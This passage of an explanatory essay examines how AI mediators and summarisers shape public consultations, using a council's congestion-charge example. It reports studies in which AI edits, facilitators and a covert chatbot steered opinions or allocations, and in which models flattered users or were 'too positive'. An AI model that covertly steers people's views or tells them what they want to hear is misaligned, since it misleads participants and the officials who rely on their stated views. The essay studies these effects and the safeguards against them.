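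Leaving out opinions would be particularly unfair if it mainly affected people who write in non-standard English or use slang. The department checked whether the tool assigned themes less accurately for some groups than for others, and found no evidence that it did. As safeguards, the department keeps demographic details out of the models' instructions and has people review the themes. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* wrongly reports that the tool was systematically less accurate for specific groups, and presents the safeguards as a response to that supposed finding.

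The check covered about 1,200 people's answers to three questions. Age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and first language together explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. The only statistically significant differences were that the tool sorted answers from Asian and mixed-ethnicity participants more accurately than those from white participants, by less than three percentage points.

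The department acknowledges that it can't rule out bias. All the participants came from an online research platform, only 11 were aged 70 or over, and only seven had no formal qualifications. The check also used human-written themes, so it tested whether the models assigned responses to themes correctly, but not whether the models proposed the right themes. If older drivers raised a concern that never became a theme, the tool could still sort their other comments as accurately as everyone else's.

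### In proportion or in full

Whether an omission is an error depends on what a faithful summary should do. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) and *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) define a proportional standard, under which each group's share of the summary should match its share of the original material. A full-coverage standard instead requires the summary to include every distinct reason, however few people gave it.

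Suppose the 1,000 participants give four main reasons for their views on the congestion charge, and the council wants a ten-sentence summary.

| Main reason | Participants | Sentences under the proportional standard | Minimum under full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The air would be cleaner | 600 | 6 | 1 |
| The charge costs too much | 290 | 3 | 1 |
| Carers need to drive at short notice | 100 | 1 | 1 |
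| Night workers finish after the last bus | 10 | 0 | 1 |

Full coverage requires a summary to mention the night workers, but under the proportional standard a sentence about them is a mistake, because it gives 1% of the participants a tenth of the text. A summary with one sentence on cleaner air and seven on the cost would satisfy full coverage if it also mentioned the carers and the night workers, but it would badly misrepresent how many people held each view.

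The choice of standard also affects how to interpret DeliberationBank's scores. If the judge gave a summary a low score for how well it represents the night workers, that would be evidence of a failure under the full-coverage standard, but a correct summary might get the same score under the proportional standard.

A proportional summary is more useful when the respondents resemble the public. People choose whether to respond to an open consultation, so the Department for Transport warns that the frequency of a theme doesn't show how common a view is among the public. Its internal guidance recommends phrases such as "a dominant view was" over exact percentages. The tool calculates a margin of error for each frequency by repeatedly resampling the responses, but this can't account for people who never responded.

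US federal agencies that propose a rule must invite public comments and answer the significant points, regardless of how many people raise them. *DOCKET* (2026) found that companies wrote mainly about costs, law firms about the agency's legal authority, and trade unions about safety. No group raised every concern, so a summary that followed the largest group would miss some of the points an agency has to answer. Models could not fill the gaps by writing the missing comments, because 60% of the claims in their comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in people's comments. Fewer than 1% of the models' claims drew on experience.

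Full coverage requires somebody to decide which reasons are distinct, and models are unreliable at this. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) describes a passage in which eight statements about schools expressed only four opinions. Four of the statements made the same point, that schools harm pupils' mental health by enforcing conformity. Models typically counted far too many opinions because they treated reworded reasons as new ones. Under full coverage, a campaign that sent the council the same objection in 20 different wordings could therefore take up much of the summary. Merging too freely risks hiding distinct reasons, as with the single theme for accessible travel.

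Automatic checks may not catch omissions either. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a model that checked AI-written medical notes against transcripts of the appointments. The model was told that leaving information out of the note was not an error. Such a check would pass a summary that never mentioned the carers, as long as everything in it was true.

One way to make the proportional standard explicit is to measure the balance of opinion before a model writes the summary. *REFER* (2025) describes a system that applies the standard this way. One model counts how often each opinion occurs, another writes a summary, a third compares the summary with the counts, and a fourth corrects the summary.

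Aghaebe and colleagues also combine the opinions first, and use a language model only to put the result into words. Their system records whether each film critic liked the plot, the acting and so on, then finds the set of verdicts that differs as little as possible from the critics' own. GPT-5 produced reasonable summaries even when it had to reconcile the reviews as it wrote, but some smaller models did much better when the system had already combined them.

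An explicit rule can still leave out a minority opinion. Suppose seven critics like the plot, three dislike it, and the system chooses the verdict that the fewest critics disagree with. It chooses "good", which conflicts with three critics, over "bad", which conflicts with seven, so the minority view is dropped before the model starts writing the summary. The advantage of an explicit rule is that anyone can see why that view was dropped.

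When a prompt asks for a fair summary without defining fairness, the standard applied depends on the model. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) gave models such a prompt. Most moved more toward covering each social group's documents equally well than toward proportional representation, but Google's Gemma 2 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku did the reverse. Two councils that gave the same instruction to different models could therefore get summaries that followed different standards.

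Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) showed 144 people simulated online discussions with different kinds of AI summary. People conformed to the majority more when a summary gave percentages of agreement and disagreement than when they read only the comments. Prose summaries made polarised discussions look more balanced than they were. A list of reasons without numbers could therefore make ten night workers look as numerous as 600 supporters of cleaner air, but adding the numbers could encourage councillors to dismiss the night workers.

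The council could publish a ten-sentence summary that reflects how many people gave each reason, along with a separate list of every reason and its count. The Consultation Analysis Tool already records how it merged early themes into the final ones, and officials write down why they kept, changed or removed each theme. If the council published such a record, the night workers could look up their objection and see who had deleted it and why.

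## How a model's wording shifts what a group appears to agree on

Even a complete list of objections wouldn't settle how far the residents agree, because a model can word the same opinions accurately in several ways. Changing the wording can make agreement look wider or narrower without changing anyone's views. It can also persuade people to change their views.

If more people endorse a statement after the model rewords it, they may have become more supportive of the policy, or the new statement may be weaker and so easier to accept. Researchers can tell which by asking people what they think of the policy itself before and after they read the statement, as they did with the Habermas Machine.

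### Nine out of ten or five out of ten

Suppose ten residents of a city discuss traffic. Five want a congestion charge, four want better buses first, and one opposes any measure. If the AI mediator writes "Cut congestion fairly", nine endorse the statement. If it writes "Introduce a charge", five do. Both results are accurate and nobody has changed their mind, but the first wording makes the group look nearly unanimous, while the second makes it look evenly split.

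The two groups may mean different things by "fairly". The five may think it fair that drivers pay for the congestion they cause, while the four may think it unfair to charge anyone until there is a decent bus service. If the council announced that nine out of ten residents wanted fair action on congestion and then introduced a charge, it would be claiming the support of four people who had asked for better buses first.

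This can happen even if the model has no bias, since choosing the draft with the most endorsements tends to favour general ones.

Generality is only one of the choices involved in framing. Each row of the table describes the same ten people.

| What varies | One accurate wording | Another accurate wording |
|---|---|---|
| How specific the statement is | Nine out of ten want to cut congestion fairly | Five out of ten want a charge |
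| Which answer counts as agreement | Five out of ten want a charge | Five out of ten don't want a charge now |
| Order and emphasis | Half want a charge, though some want better buses first | Some want better buses first, though half want a charge |
| Words for quantities | Many residents want better buses first | Only a minority want better buses first |

A councillor who read only the left-hand wording in the third row would probably take the charge as the main finding and the buses as a reservation. The right-hand wording suggests the opposite.

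A model's tone may matter too. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes an experiment in which either an AI or a human mediator helped people prepare for a negotiation. About 37% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators', and users often complained that the AI was "too positive". Afterwards, people who had used the AI rated the issues in dispute as slightly more important to them than before, while those with a human mediator rated them as less important. Frequent affirmation may have made people less willing to compromise, but the AI and the human mediators probably differed in other ways.

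### How AI changes the look of one person's opinion

A model can affect how much a group appears to agree before anyone drafts a group statement, because some participants will use AI to write their answers. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write a paragraph on each of three political questions. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The person could edit this version until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones AI had helped write.

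With AI, the same writers seemed more extreme in their opinions, by 4.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also seemed friendlier, less angry and much more optimistic. These effects were weaker, but still present, when the model started from a full paragraph rather than only a rating or bullet points.

AI also made the writers seem more alike. People whose own writing had seemed unusually hesitant gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than three. In a consultation, a carer who was unsure whether she could accept the charge might look as certain as a campaigner. An AI mediator that gave more weight to confident answers would then overestimate how strongly she felt.

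Approval from the writers doesn't rule this out. They changed the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Some may have been right, since a person can be more confident than her prose suggests. But most writers said they didn't want AI to make their political views seem more extreme, which it did on average. In a follow-up study, telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce this effect.

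### Edits that lean one way

If AI made supporters and opponents of the charge look more extreme to the same degree, the balance between them might not change. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, tested whether AI edits favour one side. They asked nine language models to turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to preserve the meaning and the writer's voice.

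The researchers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using five classifiers, programs that compared the text with posts people had already labelled as for or against. Subtracting the original post's score from the edited post's score gave the direction and size of the change. The researchers excluded edits that switched sides from the main analysis because they reasoned that a user would be unlikely to publish one.

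The edits still moved opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. When Google's Gemma 3 improved posts from Twitter (now X), it made them more favourable on every topic except atheism. Posts against feminism tended to become less opposed, and those in favour more supportive. Models from different developers mostly shifted opinions in the same direction, perhaps because they had learned from much of the same internet text.

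The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a simple left-wing or right-wing bias can't explain Gemma's results. Part of the explanation may be that AI writes more positively about most things, as Röttger and colleagues' readers noticed. The classifiers might then score a cheerful tone as support. Tsirtsis and colleagues checked their measure by giving the models various ideological viewpoints to adopt, and the scores moved as expected, with the lean in favour of abortion weakening and then reversing as the viewpoint became more conservative. This shows that the scores respond to political stance, but tone could still affect them. Asking people to judge the edited posts would be a better test.

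An organiser can't reliably predict a model's edits by asking for its opinions. Tsirtsis and colleagues compared the two and found a correlation of 0.41, so the models' stated opinions accounted for only about a sixth of the variation in how they edited. On atheism, the models' answers were favourable when they were asked directly, but their edits tended to make people's posts less favourable. A council could therefore get biased summaries of opinion on congestion charges from a model whose own answers on the subject seemed neutral, or even leaned the opposite way.

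### A bias traced to one instruction

The organiser's instructions can also produce a bias. X's "Explain this post" feature uses Grok, xAI's model, to give readers background on a post. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from xAI's published instructions. They asked Grok to explain 39 posts that supported abortion rights and 39 that opposed them, five times each. Every explanation contained three claims, 1,170 in all, and another model classified each claim as for, against or neutral.

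When a post supported abortion rights, 35% of Grok's claims backed it and 10% contradicted it. When a post opposed abortion, more than half of its claims backed the post and 4% contradicted it. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to back an anti-abortion post than one supporting abortion rights, with a plausible range of 9 to 38 points.

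They then removed the four guidelines in the instructions one at a time. One of them asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unafraid to say unpopular things). When that guideline was removed, the bias was no longer statistically significant. Removing any of the other three made no comparable difference.

That guideline doesn't mention abortion, so a reader might not guess which side it would help. An instruction to an AI mediator could have a similar effect. "Focus on practical solutions" sounds neutral, but a model might treat the charge as a solution and the objections to it as obstacles.

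The audit covered one topic and used posts from 2016, so it doesn't show how Grok explains posts in general. It is still unusually good evidence about the effect of each instruction, because the researchers changed one at a time and kept the posts the same.

### How small edits could add up

An edited post changes what other people read, and they may change their own views in response. Tsirtsis and colleagues built a mathematical model of this process, based on one that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Each person has an opinion between 0 and 1. In every round, they form a new opinion by combining their original one with the opinions they read:

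new opinion = s × original opinion + (1 − s) × average opinion read

Here s is the person's stubbornness. At s = 1 they never change their mind, and at s = 0 they simply adopt the average of what they read. Without AI, people read what others actually think. With AI, they read an edited version:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

The writer's opinion is x, and f(x) is the opinion the edited text expresses. The edit pulls every opinion towards a position v, and m is the share of the original that remains. If m is 1, the text doesn't change.

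Suppose everyone starts undecided, at 0.5, with a stubbornness of 0.2. The AI keeps nine tenths of each opinion (m = 0.9) and pulls it towards 0.8. The first edit turns 0.5 into 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03. People who read the edited posts move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.53 = 0.524. They then write new posts from that position, and the AI edits those too.

| Round | What people think | What they read from others |
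|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.530 |
| 1 | 0.524 | 0.552 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.569 | 0.592 |
| 10 | 0.583 | 0.604 |
| Equilibrium | 0.586 | 0.607 |

At equilibrium, another round changes nothing, so x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.08), which gives x ≈ 0.586. Opinion has moved by about 0.086, almost three times the effect of a single edit. Without the AI, nobody would have moved, because everyone agreed to begin with.

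If everyone is equally stubborn and the network is balanced, so that nobody has more influence overall than anyone else, the final shift equals the first one multiplied by:

(1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − m))

In the example, that is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.86. But the network can also shrink the edit's effect when people hold more firmly to their original views. With a stubbornness of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.4 / 0.64, or about 0.63, and opinion ends up only about 0.019 higher.

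Under the same formula, editing can also create an appearance of consensus. Suppose half the residents are opponents at 0.2 and half are supporters at 0.8. With the same AI, the opponents' posts read as 0.26, while the supporters' posts stay at 0.8. The two sides look closer together because the opponents seem to have moved toward the supporters.

Real edits can make both sides look more extreme, as Röttger and colleagues found. The formula can't reproduce this because it pulls everyone towards the same point, so Tsirtsis and colleagues used curves fitted to Gemma's actual edits for their simulations. They ran the simulations on a network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with invented starting opinions. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit. It was largest when opinion was almost evenly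 divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

A multiplier of 8.9 can still mean a modest shift if the first edit was tiny. The model also assumes that people take edited posts at face value and keep responding to one another for many rounds. A bias has less opportunity to build up when a council collects opinions once and publishes one statement than when it repeatedly shows residents a summary and asks for new ideas. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet measured the effect on a live platform.

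### Dividing $7,200 among charities

In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, groups of three divided a total of $7,200 in real money among nine charities, considering three charities at a time. The data contain 879 participant records from 846 people because some took part twice. Groups whose members agreed more closely had more influence over where the money went, which gave everyone a reason to seek consensus.

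The first study, with 204 participants, compared three AI models as facilitators. The second, with 675, had each group hold three discussions in random order: one without a facilitator, one with an AI that summarised the conversation, and one with an AI that looked for problems such as a silent member or hasty agreement.

Consensus, measured by how closely the three members' private allocations matched, rose in every condition. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average gain was 7.1 points without a facilitator, 8.5 with the summariser and 7.1 with the other AI. These differences were not statistically significant. A facilitator had little room to raise the score, because at least half of the groups without one reached a perfect score.

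The AI facilitators seemed to affect which charities received the money. The Global Fund for Women's average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the AI that looked for problems, and 3.8 points lower with the summariser, than in discussions without AI. A measure of consensus can't show such a change, because three people who all choose a 40/30/30 split score 100, the same as three who all choose 30/40/30.

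If the congestion charge raised £20 million a year, a 5.5-point shift would move £1.1 million from one use to another. The residents might agree just as closely on the new division, and the council would have no reason to suspect that the facilitator had influenced it.

Parisi and colleagues think one cause was that the facilitators repeated people's suggestions. In one discussion from the first study, a participant wanted to give two animal charities 40% each and an orphans' charity 20%. Another preferred 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but was willing to change. The facilitator restated both proposals, and the first participant offered to accept the more extreme one. The facilitator then formally proposed that split to the group. Repeating a participant's tentative suggestion may have made it seem like the natural choice for the group to agree on.

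That transcript illustrates the explanation but doesn't prove it, since the first participant might have moved anyway. The steering analyses were also exploratory, because the researchers had designed the study to measure consensus, not shifts for individual charities. With nine charities and two facilitators, the second study had 18 differences to examine, and some would probably look notable by chance. The results for the Global Fund for Women were strong enough (p < 0.001) to make chance an unlikely explanation, but another experiment should test them as a main prediction.

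The evidence from the first study is weaker. Gemini appeared to increase donations to an animal welfare charity, but every group in that study had an AI facilitator. The comparison therefore relied on unfacilitated groups from the second study, which had different participants.

### Feeling included

Most participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator, and many said this was because it made sure everyone was heard. That was the second most common reason for preferring either AI, after structure for the summariser and useful questions for the other AI.

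In the transcripts, neither AI facilitator made a clear difference to how equally people participated. The researchers measured inequality by how much the number of messages varied among the three members. The average was 2.2 without a facilitator, 2.4 with the summariser and 2.1 with the other AI. People also wrote slightly fewer messages when an AI was present, about 14 per discussion instead of 15.

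Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", but the sense of greater inclusion comes from the written comments of participants who liked the AI. Across the whole group, the average rating for feeling heard and understood was 4.5 out of 5 after discussions without AI and 4.4 after discussions with either AI facilitator.

Equal message counts are also an imperfect measure of inclusion. A member who writes only one message may have more influence if the facilitator repeats it to everyone. But repeating an unusual proposal can make it the group's starting point, so the facilitator may help one participant by steering the others.

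A facilitator can do more when people have something to learn from one another. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, each group member had private information about three job candidates. Groups with an AI facilitator chose the right candidate more often, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. This was partly real progress, because members were sharing information they needed. Participation was no more equal there either, so better decisions don't require everyone to say the same amount.

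### When AI agents join the group

A facilitator is separate from the people it serves, but if a council used digital stand-ins, or if people sent AI agents to a discussion in their place, AI would also contribute some of the opinions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of this in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Groups of 24 played a game in which players were paired at random and each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape, made from geometric pieces. The partners then saw each other's descriptions and earned more if the two were similar. After 40 rounds with changing partners, the researchers measured how similar everyone's descriptions had become, on a scale where 1 meant identical in meaning.

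| AI agents in the group | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | About 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | About 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 0.725 |

A few agents seemed to help people agree, a moderate number got in the way, and a large majority produced agreement again. But the groups with the fewest agents and the groups with the most agreed on different descriptions. Those with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while those with 18 listed triangles and squares. The agents began with similar descriptions, and people adapted theirs more than the agents did.

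The high score in the last row is weak evidence of agreement among the six people. The group of 24 has 276 possible pairs. With 18 agents in the group, 153 of those pairs are two agents and only 15 are two people. Most of the comparisons therefore measured whether copies of the same AI model agreed. A council that counted stand-ins together with residents could report a consensus that came mainly from the model.

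People also adopted the group's description without necessarily agreeing with it. In a questionnaire after the game, they agreed less with the final description when most of the group was AI. Players were paid to match their partners, so someone who still saw a rabbit had good reason to write about triangles.

The pattern in the table is less certain than it looks. The number of people in each condition suggests that each was run with a single group of 24, so one unusual group could account for a whole row. Every group described the same shape, and nearly all the agents used the same version of Alibaba's Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the 33.3% condition with a smaller version, similarity rose from 0.534 to 0.725, so there is no fixed share of agents at which agreement breaks down. A disagreement about a tax also involves interests and values, which people may give up less easily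 than a way of describing a shape.

### How far wording changes minds

None of these experiments shows that a model's wording can easily change people's political views over time. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people over eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

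Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer measure of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect (0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034).

Small nudges may not add up. The opinion model predicts a growing effect because the people in it keep reading biased text and responding to it, but in real life the subject may rarely come up, and people may barely notice the nudge when it does. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because researchers assign people to persuasive conversations that chatbots can't force on them outside the study.

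Such experiments do show that AI can be very persuasive when people pay attention. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants discussed British policies for a median of 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI moved opinions about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). But Tadepalli argues there is no sign of AI being this persuasive outside such studies, even though every political campaign could use it.

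An AI mediator falls somewhere between the covert chatbot and the open conversation. Participants can't avoid the subject, because the mediator asks them to read, consider and criticise a statement about it. But a group statement is usually short and isn't written to win an argument. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conversations with two AI models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same models. The reported differences imply that the messages alone, which were meant to persuade, moved opinion by about 7 points.

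A model used only to improve a conversation may not change people's views. In a 2023 experiment by Argyle and colleagues, AI suggested more polite and understanding ways for people to phrase their messages about politics. Their partners rated the conversations more highly, but neither side's policy views shifted systematically, according to *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025).

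These results make it less likely that a mediator's wording alone would turn many opponents of the charge into supporters. They are less reassuring about apparent agreement, which doesn't depend on persuasion. The four residents who wanted better buses first could resist every argument for a charge and still endorse "Cut congestion fairly". The council's report would then overstate support for a charge, even though the residents' private views hadn't changed.

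A very small change in people's views can also matter when opinion is close. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so its effects ran in both directions, but a mediator that pushed everyone the same way would shift the total. If 50.4% of residents opposed the charge, a 1-point shift would produce a majority in favour.

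## Whether participants can detect and correct a false consensus

Four of the nine residents who endorsed "Cut congestion fairly" wanted better buses before any charge, while the other five took "fairly" to mean that drivers should pay. The four could have asked the AI mediator to change the wording, but only if they had realised that the others read it differently. Nothing would have alerted them to this, because all nine had agreed with the statement.

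### Trusting the machine for the wrong reasons

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related doubt about the Habermas Machine in a May 2025 letter in *Science*. According to the summary in MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argue that participants may have trusted the machine because they misunderstood how many choices its designers had made, such as how to rank the drafts and tune the model. In a passage quoted in Pearce's *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, they write that different voting rules can produce very different results from the same opinions, and that different model settings would change which statements the machine selects.

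In the earlier example, a panel rated three drafts, and each draft won under at least one rule. Whichever draft the council published, panel members who believed a computer had simply worked out their shared view would have no reason to ask about the other two.

Endorsement still has some value, since people can judge whether a statement matches their own opinion without knowing how the machine chose it. But participants never communicate with one another, so they have to trust the machine about everyone else's opinions. Researchers could test how much this trust matters by telling half the groups, before they vote, that the organisers picked the voting rule and that another rule might have selected a different statement. If those groups endorsed their statements just as strongly, misplaced trust would be a poor explanation for the results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* recommends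 that future experiments also conceal, where possible, whether a person or an AI wrote each statement.

In their essay on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues don't discuss the letter, but they report relevant survey results. Participants felt most of the time that they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. This is good evidence against open pressure but weaker evidence against steering, because people who mistake a designer's choice for a neutral calculation won't feel pressed. Tessler and colleagues accept that an opaque system can undermine the legitimacy of its results, and propose explaining to participants how the machine works. But as *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* points out, a system could be entirely open about its methods and still manipulate people.

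People who distrust AI may stay away, a reluctance that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) call the "AI penalty" in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*. If they do, the remaining participants' endorsements will also be a poor guide to whether the public would accept the result.

### Telling steering from learning

Good deliberation changes minds, so a change of mind alone is not evidence of steering. In 2019, America in One Room, a deliberative poll led by James Fishkin, brought 523 Americans together in Dallas. They read briefing materials, discussed policies in small groups and questioned competing experts. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) reports that support among Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% after they considered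 the cost. If an AI mediator had produced shifts of that size, many people would have suspected manipulation.

It would be a mistake to reward AI models simply for leaving people's views unchanged. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explains that a model rewarded this way might keep people from changing their minds even when they wanted to.

Telling a model not to steer participants is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't prove that the model complied. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), the instructions forbid the AI to argue for or against a policy, praise or criticise a participant's position, or try to make anyone less extreme. A similar instruction made no significant difference in Röttger and colleagues' follow-up study.

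### Deliberative polls as a standard

Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose judging a model's influence on people's opinions by comparing it with the influence of a deliberative poll. If people who discuss a policy with an AI change their minds in the same direction as the poll's participants, that is some evidence that the AI has helped them learn. The comparison depends on the poll being a legitimate way to change people's minds, but it doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which opinions are right.

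The study used 65 proposals from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, voting, energy and chatbots. Its participants, 4,088 Americans recruited online, were each assigned one of 12 topics and one of six AI models. About three quarters discussed their topic with the model, for ten minutes on average, while the rest talked to it about travel. Everyone rated the proposals on their assigned topic from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation.

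For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change after the AI conversations with the average change in the original poll. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to do better after the conversations too, both on political questions (p = 0.02) and on questions about chatbots (p = 0.01). They found no such relationship among people who talked about travel, so merely using a chatbot doesn't explain the result.

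Unlike the polls, the AI conversations did not reduce polarisation. In the polls, opinions moved closer together, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, the gap did not narrow, and opinions were slightly more spread out than before, though not significantly more so than in the travel group. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models told people what they wanted to hear, but their data don't confirm it.

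Comparing proposals in this way can also miss a bias that shifts support for all of them equally. Suppose a poll changed average support for three proposals by −1, 0 and +1 points, and an AI changed it by −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. The two sets of changes are perfectly correlated, but each of the AI's changes is half a point higher than the poll's. A model that was too positive about ideas in general could have this effect.

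Deliberative polls also have framing, because somebody must write the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the experts who choose the information can't choose it neutrally. In America in One Room, the Republicans considered evidence that undocumented immigrants pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates. A briefing that gave more space to the cost of schools and hospitals could have been just as accurate, and opinion might have moved less. The council's briefing on the congestion charge could likewise open with children's asthma or with shopkeepers' lost trade.

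The organisers in Dallas had experts from both parties vet the materials, so the selection was less likely to be obviously one-sided. But experts from both parties can overlook the same people. If AI models were trained on the same kinds of expert writing that go into briefings, a model's answers might match a poll's results because both reflect the same framing.

The standard also has practical limits. Polls go out of date, and the researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since 2019. They also studied individual conversations, not group statements. To check its mediator this way, the council would have to hold a deliberative poll on the congestion charge, and if it could afford that, it might not need the mediator. One poll could still be worthwhile to test a system the council planned to use on many other issues.

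### What each safeguard can catch

A comparison with a poll tests a model's influence in general, while other safeguards are meant to correct a particular statement before the council relies on it.

| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it can miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants criticise the draft | Errors and omissions they notice | Wording that people accept for different reasons | Tested with participants |
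| Participants contest how the system represents them | Misread comments and wrong predictions | The views of people who don't complain | Mostly proposals |
| Each claim links to the original comments | Claims that nobody made | Misleading emphasis | A detailed proposal |
| Organisers repeat the process with other models and shuffled comments | Results that depend on one model or one order | Biases that the models share | Researchers have tested parts of it |
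| The report includes disagreement | Divisions that a single statement hides | The views of people nobody thought to include | Working systems, but little evidence that they prevent false consensus |

Critique rounds are the best-supported method, since participants preferred the revised statements about two thirds of the time. But people can like a revision that leaves a false consensus in place. The nine residents who endorsed "Cut congestion fairly" had no complaints. The council could instead ask them what they think the statement commits the council to do. If five answered "a charge" and four answered "better buses first", the council would know that they agreed on the wording but not on the policy.

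Participants in the Habermas Machine write their critiques alone, whereas Dembrane, a tool from a Dutch start-up, lets people check an AI's conclusions together. The blog post *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (Consultation Guru, 2026) describes how small groups record their conversations on their phones and the software transcribes and analyses them while everyone is still in the room. Participants can then dispute its interpretation, and in doing so might discover that they mean different things by "fairly". The company claims almost 3,000 projects, which suggests that organisers want such a tool but doesn't show that it corrects many mistakes.

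Nobody in the room can speak for commuters the council didn't invite, but a later round of public comment, like the one in Demos's Camden trial, might reach some of them.

### Contesting and tracing a statement

Participants may be able to correct more if they can see how the system has interpreted their views. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the machine could show people their predicted preferences and ask a clarifying question when its prediction of someone's preference is uncertain. This might help a carer whose hesitant comment the model had misinterpreted, but not if every draft left out her concern.

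*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* sets out a fuller procedure. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, or more if their views are rare, and could request other wordings. In the paper's invented example, 200 people discuss urban transport and 12 raise disabled access, but the draft mentions only "inclusive design". One of the 12 then objects that their point was about wheelchair-accessible vehicles, and chooses a better wording.

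Getting the whole group to reconsider a statement would be harder. The paper suggests a threshold, such as 20% of active participants. The 12 people in its example make up 6% of the group, and the carers in the city's pool make up 10%, so neither group could force a reconsideration alone. They would have to persuade other participants, or a human facilitator with the power to veto the statement. Challenges take time and confidence, so the people the model represents worst may not make them. Participants can also try to bias a mediator through what they submit.

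If a statement linked to the original comments, people who doubted it could check it against them. Beth Simone Noveck includes such links among her standards for AI-assisted consultation in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026), along with accuracy, room for disagreement, a right to contest the result and a clear connection to decisions.

A model could link a clause to a plausible comment that it never used. After matching clauses to comments with a similar meaning, software following the *Accountable* framework would therefore delete those comments and have the model write the statement again. If a clause about carers disappears when their comments are deleted, those comments probably produced it. A model may write something different each time anyway, so the software would need to compare several drafts written with the comments and several written without them. If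 100 carers made the same point, the software would have to delete all their comments together, because the model could still produce the clause from any that remained.

Computing for the framework would cost about $8 for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000. Human time is a tighter constraint, because the facilitators' review would grow from half an hour to more than 24 hours. These figures are estimates for a design that the paper proposes to test.

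If comments and the statement were linked in both directions, a councillor could see which comments led to a clause, and a carer could look up what her comment had influenced. If it had influenced nothing, she would have found an omission that nobody could see by checking the statement's claims. Links are less useful against misleading emphasis, because "Nine out of ten want to cut congestion fairly" could link to nine genuine comments and still mislead. Detailed links may also make people less candid if others can work out who wrote what.

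### Running the process again

A council can find out how much a statement depends on chance by generating it several times with the comments in a different order each time. If 12 of 20 drafts lead with support for a charge and the other eight with the demand for better buses, the council should publish both versions, because the residents' opinions haven't determined which point comes first. The Department for Transport's tool already does something similar for themes, though the statement can still vary when the list of themes stays the same.

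Using several models guards against the quirks of any one of them, but agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that share a bias will produce similar framings. Hewitt and colleagues tested models from six companies and found no significant overall difference in how they affected people's views, even though participants found some models much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a similar pattern in models' edits. A better comparison would include statements written from the same comments by several people with different views on the charge.

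### Publishing the failure to agree

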